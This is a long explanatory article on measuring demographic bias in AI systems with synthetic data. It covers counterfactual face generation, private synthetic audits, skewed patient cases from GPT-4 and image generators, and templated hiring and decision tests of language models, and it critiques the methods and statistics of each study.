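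IBM's system failed to find a face in 16.9% of the Black portraits, 7.6% of the South Asian ones and 4.0% of the Northeast Asian ones. It got the gender wrong for 20.0% of Northeast Asian faces, 9.0% of Black faces and 2.1% of South Asian faces. SightEngine's system missed only 0.13% of faces overall, and none of the Black or South Asian ones. McDuff and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they write that both systems failed significantly more often on Black and South Asian faces.

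To check the generator beforehand, five people labelled the gender, but not the race, of 400 generated faces. For seven faces (1.75%), most of the raters saw a different gender from the one requested. That is small compared with IBM's overall gender error rate of 8.3%, but SightEngine's was only 2.8%. If the test images had the same share of mismatches, and SightEngine's system labelled them as people did, more than half of its apparent errors came from the generator.

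Because errors are rare, random sampling wastes most of its images on faces that the classifier gets right. McDuff and colleagues also tried Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next test. It looks for the setting θ of race and gender that maximises

L = (1 − α) · L_c + α · min‖Θᵢ − θ‖

L_c is 1 if the classifier gets the generated face wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The second term is the distance to the nearest setting already found, which makes the search less likely to return to the same kind of face. On IBM's system, this search found almost 50% more failures than random sampling.

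Like LUCID, the search works back from a chosen outcome. It can show which groups cause trouble, but it overstates how common failures are.

The faces that IBM's system missed were darker on average, and McDuff and colleagues conclude that skin tone is a key variable. Fixing race can't establish that, because the generated groups also differ in anything else that differed between photographs of, say, Nigerians and Australians, including lighting and hairstyles. They themselves suggest that fringes, makeup and a lack of facial hair may explain the gender errors on Northeast Asian men.

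### Moving one facial attribute at a time

In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019), Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of single features. They trained a smile classifier on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. On real photographs, the classifier wrongly labeled 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup as smiling, compared with 12.3% of those without. Makeup might have caused the gap, but people who wear it also differ in other ways.

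A GAN turns a list of random numbers, z, into a face, G(z). Denton and colleagues trained an encoder to do the reverse, so that they could find the numbers for labelled photographs. A linear classifier then finds the boundary that best separates the codes of faces with makeup from the codes of faces without it. The direction d at right angles to this boundary is the makeup direction. Adding d to a face's code should add makeup, and subtracting it should take makeup away. If f is the smile score, the classifier's sensitivity to makeup is the average of

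f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))

over many random faces.

Moving faces along the directions for youth, makeup and stubble sometimes flipped the smile prediction, even though the mouth looked nearly the same. The scores changed most for faces that were already near the classifier's decision threshold.

Denton and colleagues warn that when adding makeup to a face changes a classifier's output a lot, the classifier may be responding to the makeup or to something else the edit changed. They found that adding makeup often altered the hair and sometimes removed a beard. They based this only on their own inspection of the images, and called for studies with human raters. They also caution against interpreting the edits causally, since the generator has learned only which features go together.

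They chose not to edit the attribute "Male". Such an edit would change whatever features go with that label among celebrities, and they feared that publishing the results would reinforce the idea that men and women should look that way.

### When the hair changes too

Researchers call this problem entanglement. Suppose a classifier's error rate doesn't depend on skin colour but is 10 percentage points higher for people with short hair. If the generator also shortens the hair in 30% of the faces whose skin it darkens, the tester will measure a skin-colour effect of 3 points. Unintended changes in lighting or apparent age can distort the result in the same way. This is omitted-variable bias again, except that the correlation comes from the generator.

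Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, found that shortening the hair in generated faces also made them look more masculine. They removed this effect by setting the direction for hair at right angles to the directions in which the scores for gender, skin colour and the other labelled attributes rise fastest, so that a step along it leaves those predicted scores unchanged.

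Because predicted scores are only approximate, Balakrishnan and colleagues also asked people to label the finished test images. These were 1,000 grids of eight faces, covering every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. The human labels replaced the intended ones, so a face meant to be a woman counted as a man if raters saw a man. The researchers discarded ambiguous and fake-looking faces, which left 5,713 of the 8,000, then used regression to adjust for remaining differences in age, makeup, smiling and other labelled features. Nobody had labelled earrings, which the researchers later suspected might matter. The study took about 520,000 judgements at 1.2 cents each, or roughly $6,000.

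Balakrishnan and colleagues compared the results with those on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of real portraits of politicians from Africa and Scandinavia. On those portraits, their two gender classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women, as commercial systems had in an earlier study. On the generated faces, skin colour made no consistent difference to error rates, but the classifiers made more errors on women with shorter hair. They point out that almost none of the light-skinned women in the benchmark have short hair, so its portraits can't be used to separate the effect of skin colour from that of hair length.

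Both findings can be true. The benchmark shows that the classifiers perform worse on African women, while the generated faces suggest that skin colour alone isn't the reason. But the generator was trained mostly on photographs of white people, so its dark-skinned women may lack other features of real African women that cause the classifiers to make errors. If so, the test would miss part of the problem.

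Editing one attribute should sometimes change others too. For example, a face made older should probably also get greyer hair. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) have the tester specify such links in a causal graph. Their program then updates the attributes that depend on the edited one and tries to preserve the rest. They tested a classifier that predicts whether CelebA's annotators labelled a face "attractive". Giving people black hair changed the prediction for 10% of faces, and 59% of those changes were towards "attractive". Giving them black hair and pale skin changed it for 18%, and 94% of those changes were towards "attractive". The method relies on the graph being correct, and Dash and colleagues describe it as an early prototype that is not suitable for deployment.

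### Keeping the scene the same

Diffusion models, which build a picture from random noise in many small steps, can redraw one part of an image and leave the rest unchanged. In *Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision*, Lui, Chia and colleagues (2024) used one to generate a picture of, for example, a firefighter. Another program outlined the person, and the diffusion model filled in the outline four times against the same background, with a Black, a Caucasian, an East Asian and an Indian firefighter. They kept a set only if FairFace, an automatic race classifier, put all four people in the intended groups, which left 24,000 images across five occupations. Crowdworkers who checked 4,000 of them found no obvious flaws in 85.1% and agreed with the intended race in 91.0%.

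Lui and colleagues asked several models to pick the right occupation from a list of similar ones, such as doctor and physician assistant. Accuracy was 6.1 points lower for Black people than for Caucasians, and 3.2 points lower for East Asians and Indians.

The diffusion model redraws the whole person, and Lui and colleagues noticed that the apparent gender sometimes changed as well. They repeated the test on a smaller set with equal numbers of men and women, specifying the gender in every prompt, and the fairness ranking of the four main models stayed the same. This result supports the ranking but doesn't explain the gap between groups. If the generator draws Black doctors less convincingly, all the models will do worse on them, and the ranking may not change.

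By 2026, image editors were good enough for testers to start from real photographs. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started with 48 photographs of people in six occupations. The researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image to edit each face into ten combinations of race and gender, keeping the clothes, pose, lighting and background the same. In their checks, 97.9% of the 480 resulting images showed the intended race and gender.

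Chen and colleagues tested five models that accept images and text, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked which of two versions of a photograph showed the higher earner, the models tended to choose men over women and often chose Black women least. When asked whom they would feel more comfortable approaching, they tended to choose women. A forced choice can make a model pick the same option every time because of a very slight preference, so these results don't show how large the bias would be in a real decision. Chen and colleagues also had models recommend a salary from a portrait and a short biography. Changing only the face could change the recommended salary, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models and occupations.

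To see how much the control mattered, Chen and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers on the synthetic faces with its answers on VisBias, an existing set of ordinary photographs. The answers for Black people differed from the overall pattern about five times as much on VisBias as on the synthetic faces for salary, but only about half as much for education. Clothes and surroundings may therefore exaggerate some differences and hide others, although the two sets also show different people.

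Editing only the face can leave a man's face above a woman's clothes, and Chen and colleagues warn that edits can also alter apparent age, expression or hair. They report that their main findings held up in tests for such flaws, and that the multiple-choice results were similar with other image editors. They used only eight photographs per occupation and don't present their results as estimates for the general population.

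Other recent studies use similar safeguards. *GANDiff FR* (2025), a test of face recognition, varies lighting, pose and expression separately and uses human judgements as its reference. *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* (2025) tests five detectors of fake faces on images from both a GAN and diffusion models. An effect that appears with both kinds of generator is less likely to be a quirk of one, but generators trained on similar photographs may share stereotypes.

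Automatic labels are cheaper than human ones but need checking too. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tests FairFace on generated portraits, with 100 for each combination of gender, race and age group. The prompts specify the intended groups, so when a FairFace label doesn't match the prompt, either the label or the picture could be wrong.

### When the synthetic population is wrong

Even if every synthetic face or loan applicant is realistic, the mix of cases can be wrong. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) measure the difference between two populations by total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. For any distance α, they construct a model and two populations for which an audit's measured approval gap is wrong by exactly α.

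In their example, a is the group (0 or 1), b (also 0 or 1) determines how the model behaves, and c is a random number between 0 and 1. The three are independent. When b = 0, the model ignores the group and approves anyone with c above ½. When b = 1, it approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0.

| | Approval rate, group 1 | Approval rate, group 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
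| b = 1 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The overall gap is the average of the two rows, weighted by how common each value of b is:

gap = 0 × P(b = 0) + 1 × P(b = 1) = P(b = 1)

For a face classifier, b = 1 could stand for dim lighting, in which the classifier works for only one group. If 5% of real photographs are dim, the true gap between the groups is 5 points. The measured gap is 25 points if a generator makes 25% of its portraits dim, and zero if it makes only well-lit portraits. Generating more portraits doesn't reduce these errors.

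The error can also be larger than α. Suppose group 1 makes up 10% of the population, and the generator misrepresents half of that group but gets everyone else right. The two populations then differ by at most 0.05, but the group's approval rate could be wrong by 50 points. A tester who fixes the attribute should therefore compare real and synthetic people within each group. The error in the gap can't exceed the sum of the two within-group distances.

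Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found large errors even with records of real people. They trained a model on Californian census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, and the true gap between men and women in its predictions was 0.01. When they tested it on people from other states, their estimate of that gap was wrong by about 0.13 on average.

### Audits on private synthetic data

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the company supply the test population. The company runs the model on its own records, adds the decisions as a column and releases a synthetic version of the table. The generator satisfies differential privacy to protect the people in the records, so adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

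They also made the generator preserve the relationship between group, true outcome and decision. On Adult and a newer set of census data, audits using these synthetic records came much closer to the true gaps than audits that drew every feature uniformly at random. But the main comparisons used ε = 10, which allows one person's record to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 22,000, and stronger privacy made the estimates less accurate. The auditor also has to trust the company to report its decisions honestly. For the approval gap alone, the company could instead publish noisy counts of approvals and rejections in each group.

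In *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, Yuan and Wang (2025) propose that the auditor create the synthetic records before seeing any model. The auditor can then delete the real records and test future models on the synthetic ones. They tried this with a privacy budget of ε = 1, comparing men and women on six fairness measures. The last column of the table shows the error an auditor would have made by reporting no difference on any of the six.

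| Data set and model | Approval gap, real data | Approval gap, synthetic data | Average error, six measures | Average error if reporting no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 19.3 points | 1.1 points | 7.8 points | 9.2 points |
| Adult, nearest neighbours | 17.2 points | 0.5 points | 9.5 points | 11.1 points |
| Adult, logistic regression | 1.4 points | 0.5 points | 8.3 points | 9.7 points |
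| COMPAS, random forest | 13.1 points | 8.1 points | 7.3 points | 8.7 points |

Yuan and Wang consider the synthetic data a good approximation because the average errors are below 10 points. Reporting no difference would also have met that standard in three of the four cases. On the Adult dataset, the two models with a large approval gap showed almost none of it when tested on the synthetic records.

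A likely reason is that the generator preserved only selected relationships between pairs of features, so it lost much of the connection between sex and the models' other inputs. Yuan and Wang report that accuracy improves if the auditor sets the generator to preserve the relationship between sex and the true outcome.

Synthetic records can also create a disparity. Among COMPAS defendants who reoffended, the shares of men and women who the model predicted would reoffend differed by 1.8 percentage points in the real data and 8.3 in the synthetic data.

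## When the model under test is itself the generator

A generator that makes too many dim portraits distorts a test of a face classifier. But people also use generators directly, for example to write practice cases for medical students or illustrate a health leaflet. The generator is then the model under test, and a skew in the people it produces is a finding about the model.

For any prompt, the probability that a model produces a person with attribute a and other details x has two factors:

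p(a, x | prompt) = p(a | prompt) · p(x | a, prompt)

Bias in a generator's output can come from how often each group appears by default and from how the model portrays each group. A tester can measure the defaults by leaving race, sex and age out of the prompt and counting who appears. To study portrayal, the tester usually names the group in the prompt and examines what the model writes or draws.

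If a group rarely appears by default, open sampling yields too few members to show how the model portrays them. If the tester instead asks for 100 people from each group, the model will produce about 100 from each, whatever its defaults are.

### Who appears when nobody specifies

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, measured which demographics GPT-4 gives patients by default. They chose 18 diagnoses and wrote ten prompts that asked for a short case, including the patient's demographics. They ran each prompt 100 times per diagnosis, which gave 1,000 invented patients for each, and compared the patients' race and sex with published US figures.

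GPT-4 exaggerated real differences in how common diseases are between groups. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in Black people and in women. Of the 1,000 sarcoidosis patients GPT-4 described, 966 were Black, 835 were women and 810 were Black women. Of the rheumatoid arthritis cases that gave the patient's sex, 97% were about women. GPT-4 wrote about men much more often than women for diseases that affect both about equally, such as Covid-19 and colon cancer. It generally underrepresented Hispanic and Asian patients, but overrepresented them in cases of tuberculosis and hepatitis B.

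The number of runs makes these figures look more precise than they are. Zack and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0 to 1 and saw little change. At 0, a model gives almost the same answer to a prompt every time. Since the output changed little at higher temperatures, the prompt alone probably almost determined the race GPT-4 gave many patients. If so, the 1,000 cases for a disease are closer to ten observations, one per prompt. One prompt asks for a "typical" patient, and a person asked for that 100 times might also describe much the same patient each time.

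In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the study on two models from early 2025 that work through a problem in writing before answering. They generated 36,000 cases and counted a gap of more than 20 percentage points from the US figures as significant misrepresentation.

| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median excess of Black patients | 15 points | 44 points | 31 points |
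| Diseases with a gap over 20 points for at least one race | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Diseases with a gap over 20 points for sex | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The newer models did worse on race and about the same on sex. The GPT-4 column comes from the published results, so small differences in the set-up could affect the comparison. Docking and colleagues also read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 cases. When choosing the patient, the model described a disease as "more prevalent in" some group but never gave numbers. Docking and colleagues suggest that the models may be producing a prototype of each disease when the tester wants a representative sample.

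Image generators can be skewed in the opposite direction. In *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*, Wiegand, Jung and colleagues (2025) generated 9,060 pictures of patients with 29 diseases, and two people judged each patient's race, sex and age. White people made up 87% of the patients from Adobe's generator, 78% from Midjourney's, 68% from Microsoft's and 28% from Meta's, compared with 20% in pooled data on real patients. Men made up 42% to 55%, close to the real 52%. But Adobe's and Meta's generators also drew women with prostate cancer, so an overall balance between the sexes can hide errors for particular diseases.

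These defaults may come from the text or pictures a model learned from. In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) searched a public collection of text that resembles the training data of many language models for mentions of the 18 diseases. Racial terms appeared near only 8% of the mentions. Of those terms, 46% referred to Black people, who make up 12% of the US population. Part of this excess may arise because "black" is also a colour and writers often leave race out when a person is white.

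GPT-4 over-represented Black patients even more, especially for sarcoidosis, lupus and high blood pressure. It also described too many Hispanic patients with tuberculosis, although Hispanic people were under-represented in the text about that disease. Word frequency in the training text therefore explains only part of the pattern.

### Three benchmarks for sarcoidosis

All these results depend on what the tester compares the samples with. Sarcoidosis shows how much the choice matters.

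*Sarcoidosis in America* (Baughman, Field and colleagues, 2016), the source that Zack and colleagues used, reports 141.4 cases per 100,000 African Americans, 49.8 per 100,000 white people, 21.7 per 100,000 Hispanics and 18.9 per 100,000 Asians. Multiplying each rate by the group's share of the US population implies that about 33% of patients are Black and 56% are white. Women were twice as likely as men to have the disease, so they make up about 67% of patients.

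| Benchmark | Black | GPT-4's excess | Women | GPT-4's excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for four racial groups and two sexes | 25% | 72 points | 50% | 34 points |
| US population | 12% | 85 points | 51% | 33 points |
| People with sarcoidosis | 33% | 63 points | 67% | 16 points |

The choice of benchmark doesn't affect the result for race, because GPT-4 is far from all of them, but it does for sex. By Docking and colleagues' 20-point rule, GPT-4 generated too many women compared with equal shares or the population, but it passes when compared with real patients.

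The benchmarks would also disagree about race if the samples were less extreme. A model that made 25% of its sarcoidosis patients Black would match the first benchmark, have twice the correct share by the second, and fall 8 points short of the third. White people make up 28% of the patients in Meta's pictures, which is 8 points too high compared with the pooled patient data but would be 30 points too low compared with the US population.

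The calculation also suggests that GPT-4 nearly always picked the group at highest risk. Black Americans are almost three times as likely as white Americans to have sarcoidosis, but there are nearly five times as many white Americans, so most patients are white. A model that always described the most common kind of patient would have written about white people. If a model had used only the rates and ignored the size of each group, 61% of its patients would have been Black, but 97% of GPT-4's patients were Black. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning also went from "more prevalent in" a group straight to a patient from that group.

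Disease prevalence has weaknesses as a benchmark for a prompt that names a disease. Baughman and colleagues counted patients seen during the year in a health care database, so a group with less access to doctors would appear to have less of the disease. A medical school might also want more patients from small groups than prevalence would give, so that students learn how the disease looks in them. Hansen and colleagues write that there is "no clear 'ideal distribution'", and warn that matching the population could nearly eliminate small groups such as Pacific Islanders.

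For pictures of doctors, the tester can also compare the samples with the real workforce. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* does this for critical care physicians and finds that none of three image generators matches that workforce. However, if women or Black people have had less chance to enter the profession, a generator that matched the workforce would reproduce that disadvantage.

A tester should choose the benchmark before looking at the samples and justify it by how people will use the samples. Otherwise, almost any set of samples less lopsided than GPT-4's can pass or fail, depending on the benchmark.

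### Answering as a member of a group

Only 34 of the 1,000 sarcoidosis patients GPT-4 generated were not Black. A tester who wanted to see how GPT-4 describes 1,000 patients who are not Black would have to generate about 29,000 cases. Naming the group in the prompt would require far fewer.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, used fixed identities to test whether language models can stand in for people in surveys and user studies, a service some companies already offer. They told four models, including GPT-4, to speak from the perspective of a person with a given identity, such as a Black woman living in America. The 16 identities covered race, sex, age and disability, and the researchers collected 100 answers from each model for each identity and question. They also recruited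 3,200 people in the US, some of whom answered as themselves and others as they imagined a member of another group would.

Wang and colleagues then deleted words that named the identity and used a program to measure, in six ways, whether the model's answers were closer to what members of the group wrote or to the outsiders' imitations. One measure turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then found the answer from each set of people that was nearest to the model's.

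Asked what it is like to belong to the group, the models gave answers as a white person that were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). The same was true in 18 of 24 comparisons for a person with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for a non-binary person. On two political questions, the count was 32 of 48 for a non-binary person and 27 for a person with impaired vision, but only 15 for a white person. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to rephrase it positively.

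These counts overstate the evidence because all six measures use the same answers. A model's answer can also be closer to an outsider's imitation of a group because both are bland. Someone guessing what life is like for a blind person may stick to generalities, and so may a language model. Even so, some answers are clearly an outsider's idea of the group. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border.

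Wang and colleagues explain this by pointing out that training text rarely identifies its author. When a text does name a group, the writer is often someone outside it, so a prompt that names the group leads the model to imitate text about its members rather than text by them. When the prompt used a name typical of the group instead of a label, the model's answers as a Black man or woman were often closer to those of real Black participants.

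The second finding was that the models' answers varied less than people's. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only three points on a five-point opinion scale. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because people placed their own answers on the scale while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers. But measures that didn't use the scale also showed less variety. When GPT-4's temperature was raised to 1.4, its text became incoherent, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

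This flattening affected nearly every identity, so it isn't in itself evidence that the models treat some groups worse than others. Wang and colleagues argue that flattening does more harm to groups that people have long portrayed as all alike. A test for unequal portrayal would have to compare how much variety each group's portrayal loses.

Wang and colleagues ran the models in the summer of 2023. They expect newer models trained on the same kind of text in the same way to have the same problems, but current models may differ. The experiment also can't show which identities a model's answers represent when the prompt doesn't specify one, because they assigned every identity and collected the same number of answers for each.

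### Balancing the output

A developer who dislikes a model's defaults can override them in the prompt, for example by asking for 25 sarcoidosis patients from each of four racial groups. If the model complies, the output is balanced, whether the model produces 97% Black patients or 33% when the prompt doesn't specify race. The balance therefore shows only that the model can follow the instruction.

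The output can also be balanced without changing the prompt or the model. Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, describe a program that first draws a list of the groups it needs from a target distribution q(a). It then keeps querying the model until it has enough people from each group, and returns a selection that matches the list. If the list called for five sarcoidosis patients who aren't Black, GPT-4 would have to write about 150 cases on average. The returned people follow

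q(a) · p(x | a, prompt)

Only the first factor has changed, as Jiang and colleagues intend. They want the pictures of female doctors, for instance, to look just like those the model already produced. If the model drew female doctors as younger than male ones, it would still do so in the balanced set. The model's defaults are also unchanged, so anyone who queries it directly will still get them.

Naming the group in the prompt may also alter the second factor. A model that happens to write about a blind patient may mention the blindness once, but a model told to speak as a blind person may make it the focus of every answer. A tester who wants to know how a model normally portrays a group should therefore use open samples that happen to include the group, if there are enough, and compare them with samples from prompts that name it. Prompts can also fail, and Jiang and colleagues found that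 image generators sometimes produced a person from a different group than the one requested.

Vaguer instructions can shift the proportions without making them more accurate. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid bias, it wrote too many women and Black patients for every disease. Telling it to consider how common the disease is in each group made little difference. Wiegand and colleagues suspect that a similar correction produced the women with prostate cancer. They think the companies may have added it to balance the sexes whatever the prompt, but they couldn't inspect the systems to check.

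Correct proportions don't guarantee equal treatment either. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues, 2024) separates the two requirements for models that turn a blurry photograph of a face into a sharp one. Proportional representation means that each group has the right share of the output. Equal treatment means that the model is equally likely to preserve a person's race whichever group they belong to.

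Suppose there are three groups of equal size. The model always restores faces from group 1 correctly, but turns half the faces in group 2 into group 3, and half of those in group 3 into group 2. Every group still makes up a third of the output, although the model gives members of groups 2 and 3 the wrong race half the time. Laszkiewicz and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which the model restores every group correctly half the time, but whenever it gets a face from another group wrong, it turns it into a member of group 1. Group 1 then makes up half the output, however many groups there are.

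To find out whether a model's associations have changed, a tester has to remove the balancing and repeat the open prompts for many diseases. The tester can also fix the patient's race and leave the disease open. Sarcoidosis is about three times as common among Black Americans as among white Americans. If it turned up 20 times as often in the invented Black patients as in the white ones, the model would still be exaggerating the association, even if the balanced samples had an even racial mix.

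## Language models deciding about people whose age, race and sex are filled in

The language models that invent patients can also judge applicants when given a description and asked for a decision. A tester can easily switch an applicant's age, race and sex by writing one description with blanks for these attributes and filling them in different ways. The tester then compares the model's answers.

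### Seventy decisions with blanks

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic describe a large test of this kind in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They had a language model list situations in which somebody has to accept or reject a person, and ended up with 96 topics, from mortgages to parole. For each topic, the model wrote a paragraph with blanks for age, race and gender, ending in a yes-or-no question. They required "yes" to be the good outcome for the person, and asked for cases that lean towards "yes" but include some reasons against it.

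The researchers read all 96 templates and rejected 26, including those about children, which would have produced phrases such as "a 90-year-old child". They filled the blanks in the remaining 70 with every combination of nine ages (20 to 100, in steps of ten), five races and three genders, which gave 9,450 prompts. A second version still gave age as a number but signaled race and gender only through pronouns and a name, such as "Jalen Washington".

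Tamkin and colleagues gave each prompt to Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, and recorded the probability it assigned to "yes". These probabilities can show a shift from 60% to 70% that would not appear in a count of "yes" answers.

### The discrimination score

Tamkin and colleagues compare groups by their log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of "yes". Their baseline is a white man aged 60. For any other group,

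score = average over the templates of (log-odds for the group − log-odds for the baseline)

They estimate the scores with a regression that covers all three attributes at once, but found that simple averages give very similar results.

A score of zero means that the model treats the group like the baseline on average. A score of +1.0 multiplies the odds of "yes" by e, or about 2.72. If the baseline has a 50% chance of "yes", the odds rise from 1 to 2.72, and the chance becomes 2.72 / 3.72 = 73%. The same score raises a 90% chance to only 96%, and a 99% chance to 99.6%.

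Tamkin and colleagues chose this scale so that bias would still show near 0% and 100%. The drawback is that you can't tell from a score how many decisions would change.

This matters because many of the templates are not close calls. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) ran an adapted version of the templates on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, in English and Dutch. When the English prompts stated each person's background and gender, GPT-4o's average probability of "yes" was between 5% and 95% for only 18 of the 70 templates. The gap between the most and least favoured of six ethnic and national backgrounds was 2.6 percentage points across all 70 templates and 10.2 points across those 18.

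### What Claude 2 did

When the prompts stated race and gender outright, Claude 2 favoured women and non-binary people over men, and every other race over white people. It disfavoured people over 60. When the prompts gave names instead, the effects of race and non-binary gender were much smaller, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Some of the names may have been weak signals of race, since human raters matched the Black names to the intended race only 58% of the time.

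Tamkin and colleagues tested nine ages, but as they describe it, their regression has a single term for age, so it fits a straight line. An estimated penalty at 80 therefore implies an advantage at 40. A model that disfavoured both the youngest and the oldest people could appear neutral.

These results are for Claude 2, a 2023 model that Anthropic has since replaced many times. Huijzer and Chen found a similar pattern in two OpenAI models, also now old, which generally favoured women, younger people and African-Americans. Tamkin and colleagues offer two guesses about the cause, but tested neither. The people who rated answers during training may have had different preferences from the average American voter, or the model may have overgeneralised from training examples meant to counter racism and sexism.

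They tested whether instructions in the prompt could reduce the effect. In one of the most successful, they told the model that the profile included protected characteristics only because of a technical quirk, and that it should decide as if it had seen a version without them. In another, they said that discrimination in either direction would have legal consequences. With these instructions, the average score fell to about 0.15, enough to raise a 50% chance to 54%. The new decisions correlated with the old ones at about 92%.

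That average covers seven attributes. Age had the opposite sign from the others, so if the researchers kept the signs when averaging, some of the bias cancelled out. The correlation is also hard to interpret because the old decisions were the biased ones. A better comparison would be with the model's decisions on profiles with the age, race and gender deleted. A company that can add an instruction to ignore these details can often delete them too, although clues such as names and dates may remain.

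Instructions worked less well for Huijzer and Chen. Their best one stated rules about equality, gave the model the role of an unbiased expert and set out steps to follow. It narrowed the gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27% on average. They used different wording and a different measure, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but an instruction that worked on Claude 2 may not work on a company's own model.

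### A 90-year-old junior accountant

One of the templates describes an accountant who has an excellent degree and "a few years of experience at a small firm" but would need extensive training. A 30-year-old who fits this description is an ordinary applicant. A 20-year-old would have had to finish university and work for several years as a teenager. A 90-year-old would have started their career in their eighties, or the description leaves out about sixty years of their life.

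If the model is less likely to hire a woman when only her age is switched to 90, it may be penalising her age or reacting to a career that is strange for a 90-year-old. Switching can't separate these explanations, because changing her age also changes how unusual her career is. Lengthening the career to match the age would produce more believable people, but the tester would then be fixing age rather than switching it, and the extra experience could hide a penalty for being old.

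Age is also a legitimate consideration in some of the 70 decisions, such as whether to approve someone's enlistment, an organ transplant or an adoption. A recruiting officer could reasonably turn away a 90-year-old. A single age score averages these decisions with ones about credit cards and refunds, where age should hardly matter.

Tamkin and colleagues had three raters judge each of 135 filled-in questions, and the average score for being well written and sensible was 4.76 out of 5. But a question can be well written and sensible even if the person in it is very unusual.

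Huijzer and Chen provide the strongest evidence that implausible ages don't explain everything, since they used only the ages 25, 45 and 65. Both of their models still favoured 25-year-olds over 65-year-olds, and the difference was significant in seven of the eight combinations of model, language and prompt type. For GPT-4o in English, with background and gender stated, the score was 0.235, enough to raise a 50% chance to 56%. A 65-year-old with a short career is still unusual, so even this may overstate the effect of age alone.

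### Copying the résumé experiments

Social scientists have long tested human decision-makers with paired audits, in which they submit two cases that differ only in the group they signal. In the best-known example, published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés, some with names common among white Americans and others with names common among Black Americans. Employers called back the résumés with white names about 50% more often (roughly 9.7% against 6.5%). In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters reported a much larger experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the biggest US companies.

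In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) replaced the employers with 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each model saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

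GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, output "yes" for white names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

Gao and colleagues report that Kline, Rose and Walters found a gap of 1.6 percentage points within employers, so by that measure GPT-3.5 looks slightly more biased than those companies. However, a gap of two points means something different for GPT-3.5, which said "yes" to 91% of candidates, than for employers in such experiments, who call back very few. White names had about 1.3 times the odds of Black names with GPT-3.5, and about 1.5 times the odds in the 2004 experiment.

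### 953 against 443

Most pairs say nothing about which name the model favours, because both candidates get the same answer. For GPT-3.5, the answers differed in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%. In 953 of them only the white name got a "yes", and in 443 only the Black name did. The gap is the difference between these counts, divided by the number of pairs:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12%

If the model favoured neither group, each of the 1,396 pairs would be like a coin toss. We would expect about 698 in each direction, with a standard deviation of √1,396 / 2, or about 19. The actual count of 953 is more than 13 standard deviations above that. McNemar's test makes the same comparison. With b and c for the two counts,

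χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. The test treats the pairs as independent, but each advertisement appears in four pairs, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole advertisements. This gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points for the gap.

| Model | Said "yes" | Only the white name got "yes" | Only the Black name got "yes" | Gap in points | Pairs with different answers |
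|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 5.9% |

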